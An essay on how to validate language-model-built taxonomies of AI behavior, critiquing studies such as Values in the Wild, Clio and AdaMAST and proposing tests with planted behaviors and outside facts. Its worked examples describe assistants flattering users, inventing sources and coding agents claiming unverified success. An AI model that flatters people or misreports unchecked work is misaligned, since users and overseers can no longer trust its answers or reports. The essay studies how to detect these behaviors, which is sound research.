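*Values in the Wild* reports a 98.8% match between the model's values and human judgment, meaning that reviewers accepted the output for 79 of 80 conversations. Huang and colleagues give a margin of error of 3.3 points, which would put the upper limit above 100%. A method better suited to percentages this high gives a range of about 93% to just under 100%.

The 80 conversations came from users who had submitted them as feedback, so people could read them without intruding on anyone's privacy. But users may be more likely to send feedback when a reply is unusually good or bad. At four values per conversation, the reviewers also saw only about 320 values, so even if none had been repeated, they would have checked less than a tenth of the 3,307 labels. The figure also covers only the step that produced the labels, not their later grouping into five top-level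 categories.

More important, the reviewers judged the model's list and reasoning instead of coding blind, although they were told to think of the values they would have named. Six people shared the work, but the study didn't test how often they agreed, so we can't tell whether a stricter reviewer would have accepted as many of the model's values.

Asking reviewers to approve existing labels allows for the many reasonable ways to describe the values in a conversation. A reviewer shouldn't mark "clarity" wrong for not being "clear communication". But approving a label is much easier than producing it independently.

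Reviewers can be subject to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. If they don't write down their own list of values first, they may easily look at "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence" and conclude that they were thinking of much the same thing. Reading the model's reasons makes this more likely.

Several labels may also be equally easy to approve. In the WildChat example, the assistant shortened the title for an artificial dessert because the user asked it to. Both "helpfulness" and "compliance" describe this fairly, and a reviewer who saw either word would probably accept it. But readers would form a different impression of an assistant whose most common value was compliance rather than helpfulness.

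Reviewers may also overlook missing categories. If the annotator model never uses a label such as "flattery", the taxonomy will lack that category even when every list the model produces seems reasonable. The instruction to think of other values first helps only if reviewers think of the missing one.

Researchers can measure how lenient reviewers are by replacing the model's list of labels for some conversations with the list from a different conversation about a similar task. If reviewers approve 99% of the real lists and 20% of the swapped ones, their approval is good evidence that the labels fit. If they approve 85% of the swapped ones, most of the labels are so general that they would suit any competent reply.

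A version of Chang and colleagues' intruder task would test individual labels. Readers would see a conversation with its labels plus one extra label, and try to pick out the extra. In the conversation about Islamic law and currency trading, "playfulness" would be obvious among "epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality, deference to expertise". For the dessert title, I doubt many people could tell that "professionalism" was the intruder.

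Blind coding avoids these problems. Two reviewers write down the values in each conversation before seeing the model's list, and a third person, who doesn't know which list is the model's, matches the three lists. The match between the two reviewers is the benchmark. If each covers 60% of the other's values and the model covers 58%, the model does about as well as a person, although 58% looks far worse than 98.8%. Blind coding takes longer, and some mismatches will only be differences in wording, so a quick approval check is still useful for catching obvious mistakes.

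### Rebuilding the text from its label

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a test that needs no human coders. If a label captures something important about a text, a language model that receives the label should be able to write a similar text. The test works like this:

1. A model labels the original text, for example as "negative".
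2. A model writes many new texts from that label, with a general description of the original's subject, style and length.
3. The researcher turns all the texts into embeddings and calculates the average similarity between the original and the new ones.
4. To find out what score to expect from a correct label, the researcher repeats the comparison with generated texts in place of the original.
5. If the original scores lower than 95% of those generated texts, the label fails.

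The result counts only if two other conditions hold. The model must recover the original label when it labels its own generated texts, at least 90% of the time in Hansen's experiments, and texts written from different labels must be distinguishable.

Hansen tried the test on five passages, including part of a bank's annual filing, a speech and a Reddit comment:

| What the model labeled | Passages that passed, out of five |
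|---|---|
| Sentiment, three labels | 5 |
| Sentiment, five labels | 3 |
| Focus on past, present or future | 4 |
| A topic that was present | 4 |
| A topic that was absent | 3 |
| Clear or vague writing | 2 |

The test caught the model wrongly finding the topic "investments" in the bank filing. It also rejected some sensible labels, and some results were very close to the threshold. The bank filing, for example, scored 0.623 on sentiment and needed about 0.620 to pass.

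On two samples of sentences from financial news, 68% to 82% of the model's labels passed, while 65% to 92% matched human labels. Where the two methods gave different results, Hansen argues that the model's labels sometimes reflected implications for share prices that people had missed. That may be right, but the test can't establish it, because passing shows only that the model's labeling and writing are consistent with each other.

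Hansen identifies one error that the test can't detect. If a model swaps "positive" and "negative" both when it labels texts and when it writes them, the two mistakes cancel out. Hansen considers this very unlikely, which is reasonable for such a familiar distinction. A related error is a more serious risk for labels like "flattery". A model that labels any warm reply as flattery will also write warm replies when asked for flattery, so it will recover its own label every time even though the category has the wrong name.

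Whole transcripts would also be hard to rebuild from a label, since "flattery" doesn't indicate whether the user asked about a poem or a tax return. Researchers could supply the user's message and have the model write only the reply, but the similarity score might then depend mostly on the subject. A model may also refuse to write examples of harmful behavior that it can recognize.

The label-recovery check may be the most useful part for taxonomies. In the experiment with five sentiment labels, the model recovered "mostly negative" from its own texts only 5% to 7% of the time, so that label wasn't a distinct category for the model. Researchers could run the same check on "technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision", which *Values in the Wild* counts as three values. If the model can't recover which of the three it was given, they should probably be one category.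 People should also read some of the generated replies without seeing the labels and name the behavior themselves. If they write "friendly" for replies that were meant to show flattery, the category name is wrong.

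## Testing the method where the right categories are known

Researchers can also test a whole pipeline on generated replies. If they instruct a model to write 500 flattering replies and 500 evasive ones, they know the right categories in advance and can check whether the pipeline finds them. Or they can check whether the pipeline sorts material the same way experts have already sorted it by hand, as AdaMAST did with the engineers' labels in TRAIL. Reviewing finished clusters can't replace either test. Clio's reviewers could judge whether a conversation fit its cluster's title, but they didn't know which clusters should have existed.

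### Clio's synthetic conversations

Tamkin and colleagues built their test data from the top down, starting with 20 topics they wrote by hand, such as "financial planning and investment" and "theological and philosophical questions". A version of Claude trained only to be helpful then divided each topic into narrower ones, such as how the S&P 500 has performed against other indexes. Claude wrote users' messages for each of these, in varying lengths, tones and languages, and continued the conversations as if it were answering real people. This produced 19,476 conversations, spread evenly over 15 languages. Another 19,488 conversations covered 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs.

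Clio summarized and clustered the conversations as usual, but the researchers supplied the true topics for the next level up, so Clio only had to assign each cluster to the best match. It placed 94% of the ordinary conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

Accuracy was 84% on the harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness hurt both the analysis and the quality of the synthetic conversations. Some of the topics also overlapped. For example, a conversation about a miracle cure that doctors are supposedly hiding could fit either "fringe conspiracy theories" or "pseudoscientific health practices".

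Clio had the list of true topics, so the 94% measures how often it chose the right topic from that list. It doesn't measure whether Clio would invent topics, merge them or give them misleading names. Clusters could still mix topics, but this was probably rare because there were likely many more clusters than topics. The paper's cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster, which would give about 195 clusters here, or nearly ten per topic.

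Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio without the list. They qualitatively compared Clio's categories with the true topics and found most of the categories sensible. But Clio put a significant fraction of the questions about geopolitics in a category called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The researchers call such categories valid but suboptimal. In a study of real users, this one would make interest in geopolitics look lower than it was, and readers could not tell from the list of categories where the missing questions had gone. The adjusted Rand index would have measured how closely this run's categories matched the true topics.

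### What a pass shows

Clio's 94% score shows that it can preserve clear topics through summarizing, embedding and clustering in many languages. A low score on such clean material would have been a serious warning.

A high score can't show that real conversations fall into groups like these. The researchers built the 20 topics into the test data, and Claude wrote every conversation to fit one of them. Claude also inferred topics from the conversations, so its writing and its labeling could share the same mistakes, as in Hansen's test of labels.

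Topics are also easier to recover than most of what studies of behavior look for. In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) tested eight methods on seven public datasets whose categories people had already defined. In their own method, several language-model agents propose, merge and check categories. The table gives adjusted Rand indexes for this method and k-means on ordinary embeddings.

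| Material and basis of the categories | True number | K-means, number given | Agents, number given | Agents, number withheld | Categories the agents then found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking queries, by intent | 77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 72 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150), by intent | 150 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 177 |
| Assistant requests (MASSIVE), by intent | 60 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 57 |
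| The same MASSIVE requests, by domain | 18 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 16 |
| Usenet posts, by topic | 20 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 18 |
| Forum titles, by forum | 121 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 35 |
| Reddit comments, by emotion | 27 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 22 |

Emotion is the closest of these to a behavior such as flattery, because it depends on how people say things as well as on the subject. Both methods almost completely failed to recover it. Neutral comments, about a third of the total, explain part of the failure, but without them the agents' average was still only 0.24. The human labels may also be unreliable, since the average comment is only 67 characters long. These results suggest that a score of 94% on topics is weak evidence of how well a pipeline would recover behaviors. They don't predict how well Clio would do, because Clio clusters a model's answers to a question rather than the raw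 text.

The table also shows how much knowing the right number of categories can help. Without that number, the agents divided the 121 forums into 35 groups, and their score fell from 0.43 to 0.18. The original results for two older methods came from prompts that contained some of the correct labels, which Löwe and Silcock regard as leaking the answers. When they removed the labels, TopicGPT produced 5 categories for the 77 banking intents, and the other method produced 2,764 for the 121 forums.

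### A harder test

A team that studies behavior needs test data that contains known behaviors. Suppose the team plants flattery, evasion and a few other behaviors in 10,000 transcripts, at the same rates in every topic, from tax returns to poetry. A pipeline that only sorts by topic will then score about zero on recovering those behaviors.

The transcripts should be written by models from a different developer than the annotator's. If Claude is the annotator, models from two other developers could play the assistant. Their instructions should describe an action, such as "accept the user's wrong correction", without naming the category, so that the name doesn't influence the wording of the transcripts. People should then read a sample to check that the behavior occurs, because models sometimes ignore such instructions or follow them only partly.

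The team can also include cases that the Clio test mostly lacked:

| What to plant | A good result |
|---|---|
| 500 transcripts in which the assistant both flatters the user and gives way | They count toward both behaviors |
| 1,000 replies spread evenly from blunt to gushing | The pipeline reports a scale, or at least unclear boundaries |
| 20 transcripts in which the assistant invents a source | The behavior gets its own category |
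| 3,000 ordinary transcripts with none of the behaviors | They stay out of the behavior categories |
| The same instructions carried out by two developers' models | The pipeline recovers each behavior about equally well from both |

K-means is bound to fail the second row, but the team can still learn whether anything in the output would have warned a reader.

The rare behavior tests the pipeline's detection limit. Even if all 20 cases landed in one cluster of average size, about 100 transcripts, they would make up only a fifth of it. If the pipeline scattered them by topic, at least 80 of the 100 clusters would contain none, and the model naming the clusters would probably not mention invented sources. The team could repeat the test with 100 cases and then 500. If the category appears only at 500, the team should warn readers that its study of real transcripts could easily miss behaviors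 that occur in less than 5% of them.

Ordinary transcripts matter because a pipeline may sort them into categories even when they belong in none. CLINC150 contains 1,000 requests that belong to none of its 150 intents. In one run, Löwe and Silcock's agents created categories such as "household how-to" for these requests and put 711 of them into categories. In another run of the same method, the agents put only 109 into categories.

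The team should score the pipeline without supplying the categories or their number, and should decide beforehand what score counts as a pass.

### Comparison with eight expert taxonomies

Researchers can use expert taxonomies to test a method on real material instead of planted data. Nakashima and colleagues collected eight expert taxonomies from seven software engineering papers. They gave TnT-LLM and CLIMB the same material the experts used, such as bug reports, source code and build logs, and ran each method with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. As in Clio's test, the methods had some help, since the researchers supplied the number of levels, top-level categories and bottom-level categories in each expert taxonomy.

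Coverage is the share of the experts' categories with an approximate counterpart in the generated taxonomy. To compare structure, the researchers measured how much editing it would take to turn one tree into the other. Three language models then applied each taxonomy to the material, and the last row gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| | TnT-LLM | CLIMB | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
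| Coverage, by generating model | 0.87–0.90 | 0.77–0.85 | |
| Datasets on which its structure was closer to the experts' | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | |
| Agreement at the deepest level, by generating model | 0.57–0.65 | 0.49–0.59 | 0.59 |

TnT-LLM recovered more of the experts' categories than CLIMB did, but CLIMB usually came closer to how the experts arranged them. Agreement between annotators applying a taxonomy correlated more strongly with how well its structure matched the experts' (0.46) than with how many of their categories it recovered (0.19), and the weaker correlation could easily have been due to chance.

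Agreement fell at deeper levels. On all seven datasets with more than one level, annotators agreed less about the deepest categories than about the top ones, whichever method had produced the taxonomy. The deepest taxonomy covers 483 discussion threads about problems in quantum software:

| Level | TnT-LLM | CLIMB | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
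| 3 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The experts' categories had the same problem on this dataset and four others, so it isn't limited to machine-generated categories. A study that reports one agreement score for a whole hierarchy may therefore be reporting the score of its easiest level.

Both methods also did worse when the categories required inference. The topics of complaints about fairness software usually appear in the complaints, and annotators applied the detailed generated categories more consistently (0.77 for TnT-LLM and 0.70 for CLIMB) than the experts' (0.61). Classifying semantic errors in code requires an annotator to work out what the programmer wanted and where the code goes wrong. Here the experts' categories did best (0.57), ahead of TnT-LLM's (0.44) and CLIMB's (0.35).

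For example, the log of one failed build showed that a connection to a server had timed out. The annotators all chose "Timeout Issues" from the experts' categories and "Network Connectivity and Timeout Errors" from TnT-LLM's, but they split between "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness" from CLIMB's. CLIMB had probably separated logs that looked different but had the same cause.

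### Why recall rewards long lists

Coverage is a kind of recall, so extra categories never lower it. Suppose experts have ten categories and a model lists ten, eight of which match. Recall is 80%. If the model adds 90 more categories and two of them happen to match the remaining expert categories, recall rises to 100%, although 90 of the model's 100 categories match nothing.

Nakashima and colleagues chose recall because they wanted to know how much of the experts' work the methods could recover. They also reported the size of each taxonomy, which is needed to interpret the scores. On the quantum software threads, TnT-LLM had coverage of 0.96, but it produced an average of 307 categories where the experts had 92. Even if each expert category matched a different TnT-LLM category, about 215 of TnT-LLM's categories would have no match. CLIMB had lower coverage (0.79) with 83 categories.

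*Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both recall and the match rate, the share of the model's codes that match a human code. When GPT-5 coded interviews about a method of managing software projects, it recovered 70.6% of the human codes, but only 23.6% of its own codes matched one. The researchers rightly avoid calling the match rate "precision", because a code with no human counterpart may still be a valid observation. However, someone has to check the unmatched codes before counting them as discoveries.

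### Taxonomies the model may have read

The experts' taxonomies were already public, and a model trained on a paper can reproduce its categories without deriving them from the data. Nakashima and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reduced it by choosing papers from 2024 and 2025, but models released late in 2025 could have been trained on many of them.

*DCR* (2025) distinguishes between a model that has seen a test's items and one that has seen the items with their correct labels. When the test is to produce a taxonomy, a model could score higher on coverage just from having seen the category names in the abstract of the dataset's paper, even if it had never seen any of the bug reports.

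Searching the web for the test material isn't enough to rule out memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used web searches and direct probes of the models to look for memorized questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test. For science and mathematics questions, the probes found about 38 percentage points more memorization than the searches did.

A no-data baseline, in which researchers give the model the purpose and size of the expert taxonomy but none of the material, is more useful here. If coverage is 0.85 without the material and 0.88 with it, the model contributed most of the matching categories from what it already knew. It may have memorized the paper or may just know the field well, but either way the score is weak evidence that it can find categories in new data. The safest comparison is with a taxonomy that experts have finished but not yet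 published.

### The technical-debt study

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (*ASTAGEN*, 2025) had earlier tried to reproduce three taxonomies of "self-admitted technical debt", comments in which programmers admit that their code is a stopgap. They used 88 comments from quantum software, 190 from smart contracts and 448 from machine learning projects. DeepSeek-V3 explained each comment, then proposed and merged categories in batches of 20. The researchers repeated the whole process ten times.

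Each expert name was matched with the generated name whose embedding was closest. Average similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42. Specific names such as "Layer Configuration" tended to match best, and most of the worst matches involved generic expert categories. A model has far fewer plausible ways to name a problem with a neural network's layers than to describe a vague design problem.

These scores aren't comparable with the coverage of nearly 0.9 in the later study, though they look much worse. As with theme churn, the result depends heavily on the matching rule. Lin and colleagues used the same embedding model as the technical-debt study and rescaled its similarities, so their cutoff of 0.7 corresponds to a similarity of 0.4 before rescaling. By that rule, a typical best match would count as a success in the machine learning dataset but as a failure in the other two.

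The study also compared how the expert and generated categories grouped the comments. The researchers matched each expert category to the generated category that shared the most comments with it. Recall was the share of the expert category's comments that were in the matched category, and precision was the share of the matched category's comments that were in the expert category. The F1 score, which combines the two, was between 0.22 and 0.50 for main categories.

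Shorter lists tend to score higher on this kind of recall, and a single category containing every comment would score perfectly. A simpler use of the model came close to a single category on the machine learning comments, averaging 2.6 main categories where the experts had nine. Its recall was 0.87 and its precision 0.12, compared with 0.45 and 0.15 for the full method. To interpret a recall score, readers need to know whether it counts names or members, and how many categories there were.

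### An expert taxonomy is one defensible reading

In building the smart contract taxonomy, two experts disagreed on 12 of the 50 comments they labeled independently. The more experienced one settled these cases, probably well, but a model that agreed with the other would have lost points for a reading that a specialist had found reasonable.

Even a perfect set of labels reflects the purpose it was made for. The MASSIVE requests in the table above have two official sets of labels, 18 domains and 60 intents, and both are correct. The domains depend partly on which part of a voice assistant would handle the request. For example, "I need a cup of coffee" is labeled a smart-device request because a connected coffee machine would handle it, which nobody could infer from the words alone.

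In an interview example from Lin and colleagues, an employee says that whenever someone finds a bug, teammates start pointing fingers at each other. A researcher interested in theory might code this as "Absence of Psychological Safety", one who prefers to stay close to the employee's words as "Finger-Pointing When Bugs Are Found", and a consultant as "Need for Blame-Free Post-Mortem Process". All three understand the sentence but would build different taxonomies.

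Expert codebooks for AI behavior offer another test of the method. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) studied how 60 language models respond when users push them to accept a falsehood, write something they shouldn't or endorse a bad plan. Parikh developed 17 codes for the manner of the replies by closely reading 40 transcripts. A model that read the same transcripts without any description of the study found 15 of the 17. Another model, given a one-sentence description, found all 17 but proposed 34 categories in total.

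Recovering all 17 of Parikh's codes is impressive recall, and it shows that a model can find the distinctions he found in the transcripts. But another expert might have categorized the transcripts differently. Parikh and two assistants trained on the codebook agreed only moderately when they applied it to new transcripts (alpha 0.46). He had also revised the codes after seeing where language models applied them differently, so the standard was partly shaped by their output.

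### Measuring the spread between expert teams

Experts who categorize the same data independently can reach different results. Armstrong (1997), in *The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, had six researchers identify themes in one focus group transcript. They agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently. Ortloff, Fassl and colleagues (2023), in *Different Researchers, Different Results?*, found less variation with simple data than with complex data. They recommend several coders when the data and questions are complex and open-ended, as transcripts of AI behavior usually are.

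To measure the spread for a particular study, researchers could recruit five teams from different institutions and give them the same 300 transcripts and the same research question. The teams work without contact and without seeing any machine-generated categories. Each writes a codebook and sorts all the transcripts. The researchers then calculate the adjusted Rand index for each of the ten pairs of teams, and for the machine with each team. These figures are invented:

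| Average between teams | Average between machine and teams | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.44 | The machine differs from the experts about as much as they differ from one another |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | The experts share a reading that the machine missed |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | The machine's categories are a compromise between the teams', or it has learned the field's usual ones |

With only one team as the standard, the machine would score about 0.44 in both of the first two cases, and nobody could tell whether that was good.

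Teams may differ because they wrote different categories or because they apply the same categories differently. It would help to separate these causes if each team coded the transcripts once with its own codebook and once with a shared one, a design Tamme and colleagues used for language models. If agreement is high with the shared codebook, the differences come mainly from the categories. With two coders per team, this takes 18 rounds of coding, compared with 50 if every team used every codebook. However, the result depends on whose codebook the teams share, so the researchers should choose it by a rule set in advance.

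The average also doesn't show which distinctions the teams share. If all five teams separate flattery from ordinary politeness but only one divides flattery into two types, a machine that fails to separate flattery from politeness has made a serious error. Treating flattery as a single category, however, would match four of the five teams.

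## Testing the categories against outside facts and correcting the counts

Five expert teams reading the same transcripts could all wrongly conclude, for the same reason, that an assistant flatters its users. In the speed-dating study that Pita describes, the ratings by ChatGPT and the human raters matched each other more closely than either matched what the couples later did. To detect such shared mistakes, researchers need facts that don't come from coding the text.

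Political scientists were checking machine-made categories against outside facts long before language models could write them. Quinn, Monroe and colleagues (2010), in *How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs*, used a topic model to sort more than 118,000 U.S. Senate speeches from 1997 to 2004. The model estimated the topics instead of taking them from a list, so the researchers had to show afterward that the topics meant what their names suggested. They argued that if a topic is valid, outside events should explain sudden increases in attention to it.

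Grimmer and Stewart (2013) ran the same test on 44 topics from more than 64,000 press releases by senators. Releases in the Iraq war topic increased after events such as the publication of the Iraq Study Group's report. Those in a topic named "honorary" increased when prominent people such as Pope John Paul II died. Senate committee leaders also wrote more about their committees' subjects than other senators did, for almost every committee and topic. This is predictive evidence because the category's frequency varies as expected with something that played no part in creating the category.

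Convergent evidence comes from measuring the same thing in another way. Several topics were about senators claiming credit for money sent to their states. Grimmer and Stewart wrote a codebook for this behavior, had a research assistant classify 500 press releases, and used a program to estimate each senator's total from those examples. The estimates correlated at 0.96 with the topic model's. This is good evidence that the model counted the category well, but weaker evidence for the category itself, because both methods used the same press releases and the researchers wrote the codebook after seeing the model's topics.

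Discriminant evidence shows that a measure is largely unrelated to things it isn't supposed to measure. Grimmer and Stewart describe how Wordfish, a program that places politicians on a scale according to the words they use, failed this test. Researchers often interpret the scale as ideology. Wordfish separated German parties well when given their platforms, but it couldn't separate Democrats from Republicans when given the Senate press releases. Its scale instead correlated at 0.86 with how senators balanced taking positions against claiming credit, which is a real difference between senators but would have been wrongly labeled "ideology".

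### Outside facts about one behavior

Suppose an annotator model reads the runs of a coding agent and produces a category called "unverified success", in which the agent reports that its work is correct without having checked it. Researchers could test the category against several kinds of outside facts:

| Source | Expected result if the name is right | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool logs | A script finds no test command between the agent's last edit and its report | The agent may have checked its work in a way the script doesn't recognize |
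| Task success | Hidden tests fail more often in runs with the code than in other runs on the same task | The annotator may have guessed the outcome from error messages |
| User reports | Users more often come back with a bug | Most users report nothing, and annoyed users report more |
| Controlled experiment | The code becomes rare when the software forces the agent to run the tests first | The agent may behave differently in an experiment |
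| A model trained to skip checks | The code is much more common after the training than before | The trained behavior may be easier to spot than the natural one |

Tool logs provide convergent evidence because a script and an annotator model reading the same log are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Task success and user reports provide predictive evidence, but a perfect correlation would be a bad sign, because an agent can succeed without running the tests or fail after running them. If every run coded as skipping the tests fails and every other run succeeds, the annotator is probably coding failure instead of skipped tests.

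For discriminant evidence, the researchers could check that the code has little to do with the length of the run or with how confident the agent sounds. These invented correlations show why they need all three kinds of evidence:

| Correlation of the code with | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| No test command in the log | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Failure on the hidden tests | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Length of the run | 0.05 | 0.60 |

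The category predicts failure equally well in both cases, but in result B it mostly measures length, and it may predict failure only because struggling agents take more steps.

Researchers can run the discriminant test more directly on models they have trained, because they know which behavior they added. They could train one copy of a model to skip its checks and another to sound very confident while still checking everything. The code for skipped checks should become more common only in the first copy. If it becomes just as common in the second, the annotator is responding to confidence.

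### AdaMAST's codes and task success

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* also put AdaMAST's codes through an outside test. It used recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, with five runs of each task. An agent system called ForgeCode had both successes and failures on 17 tasks, and an annotator applied AdaMAST's failure codes to all 85 runs of those tasks.

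Failed runs had a median of four codes and successful runs had three. Choosing the run with the fewest codes for each task would pick a success 67% of the time, compared with 58% for choosing at random.

The choice is always between runs of the same task, so task difficulty can't explain the gain. But nine percentage points on 17 tasks is only about one and a half extra successes, which could easily be luck. A perfect method would have scored 100%, because each of these tasks had at least one successful run.

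The annotator may also have noticed signs of failure near the end of a run and then looked harder for errors. Researchers could test this by removing the final steps before coding. Or failed runs may be longer and so have more places to find a fault. In that case, the difference should shrink when researchers compare runs of similar length.

Even a large gain wouldn't show that each code is right. Suppose a taxonomy has 30 codes, of which five detect real failures and 25 appear at random. Failed runs would still tend to have more codes in total, but the total wouldn't show which five were good. A code can also predict failure but have the wrong name. For example, "ignored an instruction" might pick out runs in which the agent was confused about everything.

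Another experiment in the paper shows how little usefulness reveals about individual codes. An agent called SWE-agent attempted 50 software repairs under four conditions:

| What the agent did at checkpoints | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 50% |
| Reflected on its work in free text | 60% |
| Checked for MAST's 14 fixed failure codes | 68% |
| Checked for AdaMAST's codes | 70% |

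Reflection without any codes produced half of the total gain. The two taxonomies divide failures quite differently, yet their results differed by only one repair, so the usefulness of a taxonomy does not prove that its codes are correct.

A better test of a single code is to repair the problem it names and change nothing else. If the name is right, that code should become rarer and the agent should succeed more often. The paper comes close to this in a case study on olympiad problems, where an automatic search redesigned an agent system in response to its failure codes. One code was for combining conflicting answers badly. In response, the search gave the verifier more influence over the final answer, and the system's score on development problems increased from 0.50 to 0.55. But the search also made changes in response to two other codes at the same time, so we can't attribute the improvement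 to any one change. The paper doesn't present the case study as causal evidence.

### When the coding creates the correlation

Outside facts are especially important when a study reports a relationship between two codes, because the annotator can create that relationship while reading. *Values in the Wild* reports several such relationships. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the user's values, the assistant's values, and whether the assistant supported or resisted the user, while a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled the task from the same conversations.

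Huang and colleagues count a value as "mirrored" when the same label is applied to both the user and Claude. Among conversations in which the user expressed a value, they found mirroring in 20.1% of those where Claude supported the user, 15.3% of those where it reframed the user's concerns, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. They ask whether the mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or a form of sycophancy. To answer that, researchers first need to know how much of the measured mirroring was introduced by the coding.

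Suppose 100 users say they care about honesty, and the assistant expresses honesty in 10% of all conversations whatever the user says. An accurate annotator would apply the honesty label to ten of these 100 conversations. But an annotator that has just read the word "honesty" in a user's message may also apply the label to ordinary replies. If it does so in 20% of the other 90 conversations, it adds 18 false labels. The assistant then seems to express honesty to 28% of the users who say they value it and 10% of everyone else, even though users' statements don't affect how often it does so.

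The definitions could also have contributed. The annotator was told to count supporting the user's values as a way of expressing values, and "strong support" meant reinforcing and building on them. A reply that supports a user who values authenticity therefore almost has to count as expressing authenticity, so part of the gap between 20.1% and 1.2% follows from what the labels mean.

Coincidence probably explains fewer of the matches. Six values, including "clarity" and "professionalism", appear in both of the study's lists of the ten most common values. If the labels on the two sides were unrelated, these six would match by chance in about 3% of the conversations where the user expressed a value. Rarer values would add a few more chance matches.

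The study's statistical tests don't resolve the problem. Huang and colleagues used chi-square tests to find labels that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest, and they applied a strict correction for testing so many pairs. This protects against chance associations, but not against an annotator's tendency to assign certain labels together. With 308,210 conversations, even a slight tendency could produce a statistically significant result.

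One remedy is to use separate annotators from different developers, one for the user's values and another for the assistant's. They need a shared, fixed codebook, because otherwise one might label a value "authenticity" and the other label the same value "genuineness", and the count would miss real mirroring. Separate annotators help less if both read the whole conversation, since each can be influenced by the other speaker's words.

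Hiding one speaker's text is therefore a stronger test. The annotator codes the user's messages without seeing the replies, and the replies without seeing the messages. Researchers can then pair each user's labels with those for a reply from a different conversation about the same task, which shows how much mirroring the task alone produces. These results are invented:

| How the researchers coded and paired the text | Mirroring |
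|---|---|
| The annotator saw the whole conversation | 20% |
| The annotator saw only the speaker it was coding | 12% |
| The same labels, paired with a reply from another conversation on the same task | 7% |

Here, 8 of the 20 points depend on the annotator seeing both speakers. Another 7 would occur between any user and any assistant on the same kind of task, since people who want marketing copy often ask for authenticity and assistants often supply it. The remaining 5 points are specific to this user and reply.

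Some of the 8 points may still be real. A reply such as "Yes, keep it that way" can support a value that only the user has named, and an annotator that sees only the reply will miss it. For a sample of these cases, researchers could remove the stated value from the user's message and leave the reply unchanged. People could then judge whether any change in the assistant's label was justified.

Even mirroring that passes these tests doesn't show that Claude adopted the user's value. Huang and colleagues note that their method doesn't record who expressed a value first. They often assume that Claude follows the user. This is reasonable because the user speaks first, but in a long conversation the user may also repeat Claude's words. Coding the messages in order would show who expressed the value first.

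### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Unequal error rates, which reversed the ranking of two models in the earlier sycophancy example, can distort comparisons even when the annotator model is highly accurate. Researchers often defend an annotator by reporting its accuracy, which doesn't rule out such distortions. Suppose two target models each produce 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain flattery. An annotator finds every real case but also wrongly flags 100 transcripts, all from the second model. It labels 1,900 of the 2,000 transcripts correctly, an accuracy of 95%, but reports flattery in 5% of the first model's transcripts and 15% of the second's.

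*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes this point about 95% accuracy in research on companies. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a language model used to find side effects in patients' records must make errors equally often for treated and untreated patients. Different annotator models also make different errors, so the estimate depends on which one the researchers chose.

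Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions. They use "LLM hacking" for any case in which the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. They took 37 labeling tasks from 21 social science datasets, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models produced 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task.

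The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and again with each set of machine labels, running 1.4 million regressions in total. When the results differed, they counted the result from the machine labels as wrong.

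They distinguished four types of error. The table gives the rates for the model with the lowest overall risk and the one with the highest:

| Error | What the machine labels do | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | Show a significant difference where the human labels show none | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Type II | Miss a difference that the human labels show | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Type S | Show a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% | 15.7% |
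| Type M | Find the right direction but the wrong size (average error in size) | 40.5% | 77.1% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it is half the sum of the first three rates. It was 31.2% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for Llama-3.2-1B, barely better than the 52.6% for labels assigned at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimate was within 10% of the true size only 2.7% of the time.

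Better labeling usually reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half of the time. In another, the risk was 16% even with an F1 score of 96%. For several models and tasks, the machine labels raised the risk more than the same number of random errors would have, which suggests that the errors were concentrated in one of the groups. The risk was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed closely.

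A dishonest researcher who tried all the models and prompts but reported only one combination could find a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none, hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3% of them. Even if limited to the seven best models, the researcher could find false differences for 69.7% of the hypotheses. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

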